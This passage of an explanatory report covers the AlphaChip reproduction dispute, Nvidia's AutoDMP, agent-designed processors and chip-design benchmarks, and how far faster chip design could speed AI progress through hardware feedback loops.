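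Google also ran a blind comparison in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip ranked first most often, followed by human experts and then two commercial programs. It beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. Because the rankings were based on final measurements, they are stronger evidence than a proxy cost. But Google hasn't published the layouts, and Goldie and colleagues say software licences prohibit a public comparison with the commercial programs.

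Critics inside and outside Google doubted that AlphaChip was better than older methods. An internal study in 2022 found that simulated annealing, the search method NVCell uses for transistors, did better when properly implemented. Google declined to publish the study, and its review committee said the experiments didn't support the conclusions. Cheng and Kahng, whose group at San Diego also developed CPCell, reached a similar conclusion after testing AlphaChip on open designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Igor Markov combined the two studies in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) and accused Google of withholding steps and data that others needed to reproduce the work.

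Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not run the method as published. They had these main objections:

- The group did no pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare this to testing AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, without letting it see a game first.
- The group used 26 processes to collect experience, where Google had used 512, and eight GPUs where Google had used 16.
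- It stopped training too early.
- It tested designs for 45 nm and 12 nm processes, whereas Google works at 7 nm and below, where wires run out of room sooner.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Dean is an author of both the *Nature* paper and the reply. Kahng was senior author of RePlAce, a program that Google claimed to have beaten. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written the internal Google study, though his article didn't say so. The ACM, which published the article, has since added a notice that it is investigating the content and disclosures.

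*Nature* ran its own investigation. Goldie and colleagues quote one of its editors as finding "little that actually needs correcting", and in September 2024 the journal published an addendum with more detail about the method. Markov had also alleged selective reporting and other misconduct, which Google's authors deny. *Nature* let the paper stand, but engineers can't use that decision to choose between programs.

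### The second test

In August 2024 Google released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, which allowed Cheng and colleagues to answer most of the objections. They started from Google's trained network, used 256 collecting processes and trained for twice as long as recommended. They kept eight GPUs because Google's researchers had recommended that setup in a 2022 paper. They also added designs in ASAP7, the imaginary 7 nm process, and used commercial software to finish and measure each layout.

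These are the total lengths of wire in the finished ASAP7 designs, in metres:

| Design | Macros | Pre-trained AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Commercial program | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool Group | 324 | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

Cadence's commercial program needed 15% to 31% less wire than AlphaChip. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine combinations of design and process, but AlphaChip did better than annealing on one measure of timing in six of the nine.

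However, AlphaChip required much more computation. If one GPU counts as ten CPUs, it used about 21,500 CPU-hours on BlackParrot in a 45 nm process, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial program. Human experts took less than 12 hours for each design.

Cheng and colleagues may still have run AlphaChip badly, but their result on Google's own 7 nm version of Ariane makes this less likely. They got a proxy cost of 0.761 with AlphaChip, lower and therefore better than the 0.787 Google had published as a reference, and 0.750 with annealing.

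The same design shows why a low proxy cost may not mean a good chip. The commercial program's layout had a much worse proxy cost, 0.946, but its estimated wire length was 21% shorter than AlphaChip's. Cheng and colleagues also completed 30 AlphaChip layouts of the ASAP7 Ariane and compared them in pairs. The layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs, but better worst-case timing in only slightly more than half. Google had objected to a similar analysis in 2023 because it included only layouts with low proxy costs, and this one has the same limitation. A cost that can separate bad layouts from good ones may still be a poor guide to which good layout is best, and an optimiser spends most of its time comparing good layouts.

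Google was right on some points. In 2023 the San Diego group found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10% shorter if the program received an earlier rough placement of the cells. Google said the earlier placement made no difference, and in the new tests it made almost none. Pre-training also helped on a design with 532 macros, where an agent without it never learned to produce good layouts. The pre-trained agent produced good layouts but took 189 hours. Annealing found a layout with 12% less wire in ten hours. On the smaller Ariane designs, pre-training saved little time.

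Cheng and colleagues write that they knew of no successful reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. Their own study also doesn't test AlphaChip as Google uses it today. Google now recommends DREAMPlace, the GPU program mentioned earlier, for positioning the clusters, and the main comparison leaves this option out because it wasn't in the *Nature* method. Google can also pre-train on its own earlier TPU blocks, which probably resemble the next ones much more than they resemble Ariane. AlphaChip could therefore be useful for TPUs and still be a poor choice for a company without Google's data and computers. The public evidence doesn't support the broader claim that reinforcement learning places macros better than the best conventional methods.

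Public tests could have settled much of this earlier. The *Nature* paper offered its code on "reasonable request", but Communications of the ACM notes that this phrase is hard to interpret when the work is also a trade secret. The magazine later asked Google for benchmark results showing AlphaChip's performance, and the company didn't provide them. Google's authors complain in turn that the San Diego group wouldn't share some of the files behind its 2023 results.

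The dispute is relevant to NVCell because Nvidia's evidence is of the same kind. A company has little reason to put bad layouts into its own chips, so regular use is good evidence that a tool works. It is much weaker evidence that the tool beats the alternatives, since outsiders can't see how hard the company tried to make those work. Cheng and colleagues improved the proxy cost of their own annealing program by up to 26% between the two studies, which shows how much the result of a comparison can depend on the effort put into the baseline. NVCell's comparisons at least use the final width of a cell, which is easy to measure, and the programs from Bonn and San Diego give some outside check on what is possible.

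### Nvidia's AutoDMP

Nvidia's AutoDMP searches for good settings for DREAMPlace, which places the macros, instead of training an agent to place them. It was published in 2023, and its authors include Ren and Khailany from the NVCell team.

DREAMPlace is an analytical placer. It treats the position of every block and cell as a number that can change smoothly, and reduces a cost of roughly this form:

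cost = wire length + λ × crowding

The wire length term pulls connected blocks together. RePlAce implements the crowding term by treating each block as an electric charge, so that blocks in a crowded area repel each other. At each step, the program calculates which small movement of every block would reduce the combined terms fastest, and moves all the blocks at once. AlphaChip instead fixes the position of one macro before placing the next.

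According to the slides for Dally's 2023 talk, analytical methods that place macros and cells together give the best quality. This is closer to the critics' view than to Google's, and it fits the second San Diego test, where the Cadence program that did so well also places them together. The slides list two weaknesses of DREAMPlace. It treats macros much like cells, which can leave macros in positions that aren't allowed, and its results depend heavily on settings such as where the blocks start, for example in the centre of the chip or in the upper right corner.

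AutoDMP corrects the illegal positions and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose DREAMPlace's settings. It runs DREAMPlace, scores the layout for wire length, density and congestion, and uses all the scores so far to pick the next settings to try. Because it treats the three measures as separate goals, it produces a range of layouts along a Pareto front. Engineers can then put the most promising layouts through the slow final steps.

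This is practical only because each trial is quick. At DREAMPlace's best speed of five minutes per placement, 100 trials run one after another take a little over eight hours. At nearly four hours each, they would take more than two weeks. In his slides, Dally criticises commercial products that use reinforcement learning to select software settings, such as Cadence's Cerebrus and Synopsys's DSO.ai, for being slow and needing massive amounts of computing.

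AutoDMP's scores are similar to the parts of AlphaChip's proxy cost, so AutoDMP could also optimise the wrong thing. Goldie and colleagues point out that Nvidia's researchers found these scores do correlate with final results. Nvidia has released AutoDMP's code and tried it on public designs such as MemPool, so other groups can check this. It's unclear from the slides whether Nvidia uses AutoDMP on its GPUs.

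### Agents that explore architectures

Dally also told Dean that Nvidia uses AI to compare architectures, which happens before there is anything to place. Tom's Hardware reports that agents run large numbers of experiments, evaluate different directions and narrow the options, which speeds up decisions early in a project. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists exploring new layouts as one of Nvidia's five uses of AI. Neither source gives any figures or names a design that the agents chose, so Dally's word is currently the only evidence for this part of Nvidia's account.

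Nvidia has published work on generating architectures with older methods. Dally's slides describe a small accelerator for running transformers that Nvidia researchers designed with a program called MAGNet. The 5 nm chip has an area of 0.153 mm², can do 1,024 multiplications of 4-bit numbers per clock cycle, and reaches up to 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt. This shows that Nvidia can turn a partly automated design into working silicon, but the chip is thousands of times smaller than a GPU and the work predates today's language model agents.

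University research makes Dally's account plausible. An ordinary optimiser receives only a score from the simulator, while a language model can also use general knowledge of computers and the simulator's detailed statistics. Suppose a program multiplies two 256-by-256 matrices, with four bytes per number. Each matrix takes 256 KB, so the two inputs and the result take 768 KB. An engineer can work out that a 1 MB cache will hold everything and that 2 MB would mostly waste power, but an optimiser that receives only scores has to run simulations to find this out.

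In *AgentDSE*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator to a general coding agent, with no further training on chip design, and let it reason in this way. Its tasks included choosing the caches for a CPU and deciding how an AI accelerator should divide up and order its calculations, which determines how often it can reuse data before fetching more. The agent found designs at least as good as those from conventional methods, with up to 100 times fewer simulations. Conventional methods typically need tens of thousands, so the agent may need only a few hundred. At an hour per simulation, that would reduce 20,000 hours of computing to 200.

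Language models can also invent new mechanisms instead of choosing values for existing settings. In *Agentic Architect*, Kypriotis (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite parts of a simulated CPU, using the results of earlier attempts as feedback. One part was the prefetcher, which predicts what data a program will need and loads it in advance. Over 213 recorded workloads, the best new prefetchers for two levels of cache added as much as 6.7% and 2.6% to the speed-up from the strongest existing designs. A new rule for choosing which data to remove from a cache gained up to 1.7%. Even small improvements are impressive because researchers have worked on these mechanisms for decades, though the model started from a human design each time.

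These experiments cover CPUs and accelerators, but a GPU architecture involves many more interacting choices. They also depend on simulators, which simplify the real chip much as AlphaChip's proxy cost does. An agent that runs thousands of experiments is more likely than a person to find a design that looks good only because the simulator leaves something out, such as the length of a wire or the heat in one corner of the chip. Nvidia can check for this by running synthesis and placement on the agents' best few designs before choosing one.

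## How far off is a chip designed end to end by AI?

Dally told Dean that he would love to say "Design me a new GPU", go skiing for a couple of days and come back to find it done. He said this is a long way off, Computer Weekly reports. He expects that a master agent will eventually direct specialised agents, which would negotiate the architecture with one another as engineers do in meetings today.

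Companies are already building systems roughly like this. In September 2026 the EDA company Synopsys announced Autopilot, a set of seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of the year. Li (2026), who works for the chip design startup Nova Silicon, goes further in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* and proposes an enormous "AI-organization" that designs chips autonomously.

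### What the agents would have to do

An end-to-end system would have to write the specification and then carry out every stage of the design, from architecture to routing. Its layout would have to pass sign-off, the final checks of timing, power and geometry before tape-out. The system would also have to revise earlier work whenever a later stage exposed a mistake.

Suppose the agent that plans the architecture assumes a multiplier finishes in one clock cycle. The RTL works in simulation, which ignores wire length, but after routing the signal needs 1.2 cycles. The agents could slow the clock by 17% or spread the multiplication over two cycles. The second option would delay the result by a cycle, so they would have to change and reverify every block that uses it.

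In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) call late changes to the RTL the most expensive and painful part of the process, and argue that an agent has to cover every stage to save much time or money. They say verification often accounts for over half of the total cost, so an agent that did everything else for free would often save less than half.

### A processor from a 219-word specification

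Krishna and colleagues work for Verkor, a startup whose agent designed a small processor from a 219-word document. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* calls the company "Verkoran" and gives the month as April, but Krishna and colleagues' paper is dated 11 March 2026, five days before the GTC keynote.

The document described a processor for RISC-V, an open instruction set, with a five-stage pipeline that works on up to five instructions at once. It set a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average and a target speed of 1.6 GHz. The agent also received the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. It worked like this:

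1. It wrote a design proposal and traced instructions through it, cycle by cycle, to look for mistakes.
2. It wrote the RTL for each module along with a testbench, and fixed the module until it passed.
3. It ran test programs on the whole processor and compared the results with Spike's.
4. It used open-source software to place and route the design, read the timing reports and changed the RTL where signals arrived too late.

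In one test the processor wrote a value to the wrong register. The agent turned the signal recording into a table and found the cause. After the program jumped to a new address, the processor still carried out an instruction it had already fetched from the old one.

After 12 hours the agent had several complete layouts, and the best ran at 1.48 GHz, a little below the target. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to a 2011 Intel Celeron. They tested the design only in simulation, and nobody could manufacture this layout because it uses ASAP7, the imaginary 7 nm process. The paper mentions tens of billions of tokens but doesn't name the language models.

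Nobody intervened during the run, though people decided when to stop it. They also had to write the specification carefully, because without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Some of its mistakes came from treating RTL like ordinary software. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the circuit's delay, but the timing reports showed otherwise. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects are still needed to guide such systems.

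A processor this small is now cheap to design. Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes four runs on a single workstation using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a little help from Opus 4.6. They took 2 hours and 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of tokens. The agent first designed a five-stage processor without a multiplier for a 130 nm process. It then moved the same RTL to ASAP7, where the processor reached 1.50 GHz on the first attempt. The move took half an hour and didn't require porting a cell library, because ASAP7 already has one.

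Public RISC-V designs may have helped both agents, since many were probably in the language models' training data. Krishna and colleagues dismiss this objection as specious without giving a reason.

Without its caches, Verkor's processor covers 2,809 square micrometres, so about 290,000 copies would fit in the area of Nvidia's Hopper GPU. That ratio overstates the difference in design work, because a GPU contains many copies of the same blocks. But getting every block right becomes harder as the number of different blocks grows. If a chip had 300 different blocks and the agents got each one right 99% of the time, they would get all 300 right only 5% of the time.

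### Larger designs since March

Verkor published a follow-up in May. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a new version of its agent, which used models released in April and could handle tasks 80 times larger. The agent spent 80 hours designing VerTQ, a circuit that helps run language models. As a language model writes, it stores data about the text so far, and a Google method called TurboQuant compresses this data to less than a quarter of its size. VerTQ does the compression in hardware, along with the calculations that use the data.

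People gave the agent about a page of instructions, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version of TurboQuant. The agent chose the architecture itself, which its first version had done badly. It laid out VerTQ for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. The design would cover an estimated 5.7 mm² in a TSMC 16 nm process, less than 1% of the area of a Hopper chip.

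The agent found and fixed a serious bug, a formula for exponentials that was too inaccurate for some inputs. But Verkor was short of servers, so in tests the agent could run a complete small language model only with a context of 64 tokens. Its instructions were also to leave out all error handling. Krishna and colleagues write that human review has become the main bottleneck.

*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, gives only two cases of language models designing AI accelerators, VerTQ and a simplified arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU. It describes evaluation on such chips as scarce.

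Other groups have tried more ambitious processors. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November the startup Architect Labs announced Frostbite, a CPU with a new architecture designed by agents. It achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. These are pre-silicon results, so the power figures are estimates.

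People still direct much of this work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated the project while a smaller model wrote and analysed the RTL. The team ran some of the results on an FPGA board. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. The coordinating agent sent the other agents tasks with acceptance criteria, which is closer to giving orders than to the negotiation Dally imagines.

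### Chips that reached manufacture

The most advanced manufactured chip that AI is known to have helped design is probably Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running language models. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June and said its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and that the chip company Broadcom contributed its expertise in turning a design into silicon.

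The chip works. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three public models. AI helped the team explore implementations and shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. It also improved the arithmetic circuits, which is the kind of work PrefixRL does. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the design came from AI or how long the project would have taken without it.

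The schedule is also hard to interpret. OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out and credits AI with making this possible. In *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, Peddie dates the start to mid-2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. Both could be right if OpenAI spent the first seven months on research and planning. Either way, the tape-out date means the models that helped with the design are more than a year old.

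Agents have had a larger role in much simpler chips. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a competition in which students used a language model to write and revise RTL. The organisers submitted 11 designs for manufacture in SkyWater's old 130 nm process, including an encryption circuit that runs at 57 MHz. All 11 passed the physical checks, but mentors and professional engineers had finished nine of them. The paper rejects the idea that a language model designed a correct chip autonomously.

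There is therefore no public example of a large chip that AI agents designed from specification to layout and that worked after manufacture. Companies may have made one without disclosing it, but a startup with such a chip would have strong reason to announce it.

### Where agents still fail

Recent benchmarks suggest that agents have trouble completing even small designs reliably. In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (2026), Deng, Chen and colleagues gave agents the finished RTL of a small RISC-V processor and had them take it through synthesis and layout with commercial software. Extra instructions on chip design helped with individual steps but didn't ensure that the agents finished. Many physical design failures came from commands that work in one version or mode of the software but not in another. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), with 353 tasks and 11 models, found that models understand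 physical design much better than they can carry it out with real tools.

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on the whole route from specification to layout, using 24 digital and 9 analog circuits in 396 runs. Only 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones met all the requirements. Agents often failed to account for the effect of one stage on another, and some lost a working design by continuing to change it. Ordinary software could prevent the second problem by saving the best version that has passed every check.

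The October benchmark from Nvidia and ChipAgents, on which the best agent scored 16.6%, also covers the complete design process. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, says this makes it harder than earlier tests, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*.

### Can agents draw custom layouts?

Agents do better when people supply the circuit. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave them finished lists of transistors and connections to turn into layouts, a task NVCell also performs. The benchmark was published in November and has 165 tasks in processes from 3 nm to 180 nm, and the experiments used 40 of them. Most are analog circuits such as amplifiers, where small changes in the layout can affect the signal.

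A layout scores zero if it fails the DRC, the LVS check or a simulation of its function. Otherwise its score is:

score = 100 × c₁^w₁ × c₂^w₂ × …

Each c is a credit between 0 and 1 for one measurement, such as speed or area, and the weights w add up to 1. In one amplifier task, area has a weight of 0.25. A layout with twice the target area gets an area credit of 0.5, so it would score about 84 (100 × 0.5^0.25) even if it were perfect in every other way. Credits can't exceed 1, so a very small layout can't make up for a poor signal.

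| Tasks | Highest mean score | Lowest mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 21 public tasks | 80.26 (GPT-6 Astra, medium effort) | 4.22 |
| 19 private tasks | 67.01 (GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort) | 1.43 |

The private tasks come from designs that companies or laboratories had already taped out, and they require commercial software. They are the better guide to industrial work, though only one of the 19 was at 3 nm. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-6 Astra's public score fell from 80.26 at medium effort to 77.23 at high effort.

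On the amplifier task, five of the seven models produced valid layouts at high effort, scoring from about 70 to 96. GPT-6.1 Terra found that electrical noise in the silicon was disturbing the output. It added contacts that cut the disturbance by a factor of 35, then compacted the layout until it was smaller than before.

GPT-6.1 Sol cost $7.19 per private task, excluding software licences and the computers that ran the design tools. At that price, 3,000 layouts would cost about $21,600, far less than the cost of 80 person-months of engineering. But every layout in a cell library must be clean, and these scores give no reason to think that general agents could match NVCell's 100% on single-row cells. The agents could be more useful for the unusual circuits that NVCell can't handle.

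### Was Dally too cautious?

Agents have improved quickly at long tasks since Dally spoke. The 80-fold increase in task size that Verkor reports took about five months, although the company doesn't explain how it measures size. Progress in AI coding helps chip design directly, since RTL, testbenches and tool scripts are all code. OpenAI says a team used its coding agent, Codex, to get three more models running fast on Jalapeño within two months. AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

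If progress continues at roughly this rate, "a long way off" could mean a few years for a chip that agents design with little help. Designing a GPU in two days is much less likely. Even Krishna and colleagues, who have an incentive to be optimistic, predict that teams using their agent will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, with experts still setting the architecture and goals.

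More capable models should avoid many of the failures in the benchmarks. Verkor's second agent was already much better at architecture and timing than its first. Better models should also make fewer mistakes with commands and detect sooner that a change in one stage will cause problems in another.

AI agents would still need a specification of what to build. Verkor needed 219 words to specify even a tiny processor, so "Design me a new GPU" would not be enough. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), which advises analog designers on using agents, recommends writing every requirement as a measurable test, because agents take conditions literally and any ambiguity leads to rework. A capable agent could draft the specification for a GPU, but people at Nvidia would have to decide which customers to serve, how much power the chip may use and how much it may cost.

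Access to data is another obstacle that intelligence alone can't overcome. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a commentary written for investors, points out that real designs and mature reusable blocks are mostly inside chip companies. A model can't work out TSMC's confidential design rules from public documents. This is a much smaller problem for Nvidia than for a startup, because Nvidia has the rules and the RTL of all its earlier GPUs.

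Slow tools would limit even a perfect agent. If a block of a GPU needs ten passes through synthesis and layout, at three days each, the work takes a month however quickly the agent reads the reports. Better agents might need fewer passes, but the software also has to get faster. Dean argued more generally at GTC that software tools designed for people will hold agents back. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cadence has already seen a 15-fold gain in verification workflows with Nvidia's help. A gain of that size in synthesis and layout would reduce the month to two days.

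Finally, a failed tape-out is expensive. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a set of masks for a 2 nm chip at over $30 million. With a 10% chance of a fault that requires a new set, the expected loss is over $3 million, not counting the months spent waiting for new chips. A better agent would lower the risk, but a company would need evidence of this before it stopped paying engineers to check the design. Collecting that evidence will take time, because 59 designs in a row would have to work to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 fail.

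## Does faster chip design speed up AI progress?

Faster chip design probably does speed up AI, but by much less than the drop from ten months to one night suggests. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* gives the optimistic argument. Nvidia trains its design programs on its own GPUs, so each generation of chips speeds up the design of the next, and the new chips are better suited to running the programs that helped design them. The loop has three links:

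1. AI shortens the design of a chip, or makes the chip better.
2. Factories make the chip and data centres install it, which gives AI companies more computing per dollar or per watt.
3. The companies use the extra computing to build better models, which are better at designing chips.

NVCell helps with the first link. Its effect on AI depends on how much of the gain is left after the other two.

### Software, chips and factories

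An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops that could drive one, separately or together.

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Engineers put new code on existing computers |
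| Chip technology | The amount of computing each chip can do | Factories make the new chips and data centres install them |
| Chip production | The number of chips the world makes | Companies build factories and the machines inside them |

NVCell and PrefixRL belong to the chip technology loop. The software loop is faster because a better algorithm can go into use within days. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains when the software loop can also speed up by itself. Suppose AI researchers improve algorithms until the same computers can run twice as many of them. Progress accelerates if the larger group achieves the next doubling sooner than the last, but slows down if ideas become harder to find too quickly. Estimates from past research are consistent with either outcome, though 80,000 Hours sees a good chance of acceleration. It cites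 Davidson's March 2025 estimate that the software loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one year, and could fit in as many as ten.

At GTC, Dally asked Dean how close the industry was to a model that could run experiments, select data and train its own successor. Dean said the industry was "not quite there yet", Computer Weekly reports. But he said researchers could already describe a research area in ordinary language, such as new ways to train a small model to imitate a large one, and have a system run the experiments.

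By autumn there was evidence that AI was speeding up this work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. There is no comparable estimate for the chip technology loop.

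### What a ten-month saving does to a three-year project

The length of a project depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each must finish before the next can start. Shortening a task outside that chain doesn't make the project finish sooner.

Suppose a chip project takes 36 months from the first plans to tape-out, including ten months to port the cell library. Using NVCell to cut the port to a day would shorten the project by at most about 28%, to just over 26 months. The project would only get that much shorter if no other work could be done during the port.

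Now suppose that another team writes and tests the RTL during the first 12 months, while the library team does the port, and that layout needs both. Layout starts at month 12 with or without NVCell, so the project still takes 36 months. If the RTL takes seven months, NVCell lets layout start at month seven instead of month ten, which shortens the project by three months, or 8%.

Nvidia hasn't said where porting falls in its schedule, but the gain is probably closer to these last two cases than to 28%. Engineers can start synthesis with a preliminary library, and Dally calls verification the "long pole". Porting could still be on the critical path late in a project. If the manufacturer changes a design rule two months before tape-out and hundreds of cells violate it, an overnight run could avoid delaying the chip.

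Shorter projects don't automatically mean more frequent chips, because companies work on several generations at once. A company that starts a 36-month project every year releases a new chip every year. If it cuts each project to 26 months, it still releases one chip a year unless it also starts projects more often, which would take far more engineers than the eight that NVCell frees.

A shorter project lets designers make decisions later. Huxiu points out that chip companies have to predict demand years ahead while AI keeps changing. A team that can start ten months later has ten more months to see what kinds of models its customers will run.

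### From tape-out to the data centre

After the design is finished at tape-out, a factory has to make the first chips, which takes months because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps. Engineers then test these chips, fix any serious faults and build them into servers, which need space, power and cooling in data centres. Dean said at GTC that new hardware takes about two years to reach data centres.

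Adding a fixed delay after tape-out makes the gain from faster porting a smaller share of the total. This table continues the invented example, with porting on the critical path:

| Time from tape-out to use | Total with a ten-month port | Total with an overnight port | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 36 months | 26 months | 28% |
| 12 months | 48 months | 38 months | 21% |
| 24 months | 60 months | 50 months | 17% |

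The schedule of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip gives a rough idea of how much of the time to deployment goes to design. The chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) says that deployment would start by the end of 2026. If tape-out was in November 2025, as Peddie reports, and the first servers go into use in December 2026, the stages after tape-out would take 13 months, for a total of 22 months, close to Dean's two years. Even if AI had done the whole design in a day, the chip would have needed over a year to reach users.

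New chips also make up only part of a company's computing at first. Suppose a company replaces a quarter of its chips each year, and the new ones do 30% more work for the same money. After a year, its total computing has grown by only 7.5%.

### What AI has contributed so far

One of the clearest examples of AI changing an AI chip comes from Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. The best programs go into a database and serve as examples for the next round of proposals.

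AlphaEvolve rewrote the code for an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, removing bits that the circuit didn't need. For example, suppose a circuit multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The largest result is 15 × 15 = 225, which fits in eight bits. If the circuit keeps ten bits, the first two are always 0, so engineers can remove them and the wires that carry them without changing any answer.

The real circuit was already highly optimised, so finding anything to remove was an achievement. The change had to pass strict checks that the circuit still worked, and Google put it into an upcoming version of its TPU. The announcement gives no figure for the area or power saved. The saving on the finished chip could be small, because ordinary synthesis software can also remove some logic that never affects the output.

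A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Dean described a counterintuitive circuit from AlphaEvolve as an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In two days, the agent also found better rules for choosing what to remove from a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. The chip startup Substrate used it to make lithography simulation software run several times as fast. Lithography is the printing of circuits on silicon, so this could eventually help chip production as well as design.

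AlphaEvolve's software improvements are easier to measure, and they arrived sooner. A new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would be equivalent to adding 7,000 machines without having to buy them or wait for them to be made.

AlphaEvolve also made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, but this reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%. That part must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than about 5%. As with the chip project, speeding up one step helps only in proportion to the time that step takes.

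Jalapeño may be a larger contribution, though OpenAI hasn't said how much of the design came from AI. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, describes the chip as reticle-sized, or about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nine months is very fast for such a big chip, even with Broadcom's help.

NVCell's narrower cells would have a small direct effect on AI progress, because the roughly 0.7% area saving estimated earlier would leave room for at most about 0.7% more logic. The time saved could matter more if porting ever delays a chip.

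### How the gains could compound

A small time saving can become important if it recurs in every generation of chips. Suppose each generation doubles the computing per dollar and takes 24 months. After ten years, or five generations, a dollar buys 32 times as much computing. If AI shortens each generation to 20 months, six generations fit into the same ten years and a dollar buys 64 times as much.

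This calculation assumes that each generation still doubles performance. Much of the improvement comes from new manufacturing processes, and chip designers can't make TSMC finish its next process sooner. If new chip designs come out more often but new processes don't, several generations will have to use the same process, and each will probably be a smaller improvement over the last.

Better chips also speed up the AI agents that do the design. In the GTC conversation, Dally said that much of the delay in running a model comes from communication between chips. Nvidia is experimenting with simpler routers that carry 200 gigabits per second instead of 400 but pass data on in less than 50 nanoseconds. Dally expects this to let fairly large models generate 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second, according to Computer Weekly.

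Suppose an agent has to write a million tokens to revise one block of a GPU. At 100 tokens per second this takes 2.8 hours, and at 10,000 it takes less than two minutes. But if synthesis and layout then take three days, the faster agent shortens the whole cycle by less than 4%.

Cheaper design could have a larger effect by making more custom chips worthwhile. Suppose a custom chip costs $200 million to design, including $30 million for masks, and each one used saves $2,000 compared with a general-purpose GPU. A company has to use 100,000 of them to recover the design cost. If AI cuts every cost except the masks by 80%, the total falls to $64 million and the company needs only 32,000. Companies could then make chips for kinds of models that didn't justify the expense before. Huxiu puts the industry's labour costs at over $80 billion a year and says about 53% of semiconductor companies have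 trouble hiring people who know advanced EDA software, so the potential saving is large.

Fast porting would also make it easier for a company to produce versions of a design for different processes, or to move it to another manufacturer if TSMC had no spare capacity. The company would still have to redo the layout of the whole chip with the new cell library.

Several startups hope to profit from faster chip design. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by members of the AlphaChip team, was valued at $4 billion after its first major funding round, according to Huxiu. It says it aims to shorten chip design, have AI and its hardware improve each other, and make many more custom chips possible. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a general-purpose version of the language model behind its design platform. The model scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1,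 a test of coding agents, higher than several much larger American open models. This is good evidence that the company can train a strong coding model, but the test doesn't measure whether chips are finished sooner or work better.

Huxiu divides the startups into companies that sell design agents, companies that build training environments for those agents, and companies that design chips themselves, such as Architect Labs. The third group is trying most directly to create a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips speed up AI development. Huxiu expects this group to take longest to make money, partly because established chipmakers will see them as competitors and may not share data with them.

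### Factories, memory and power

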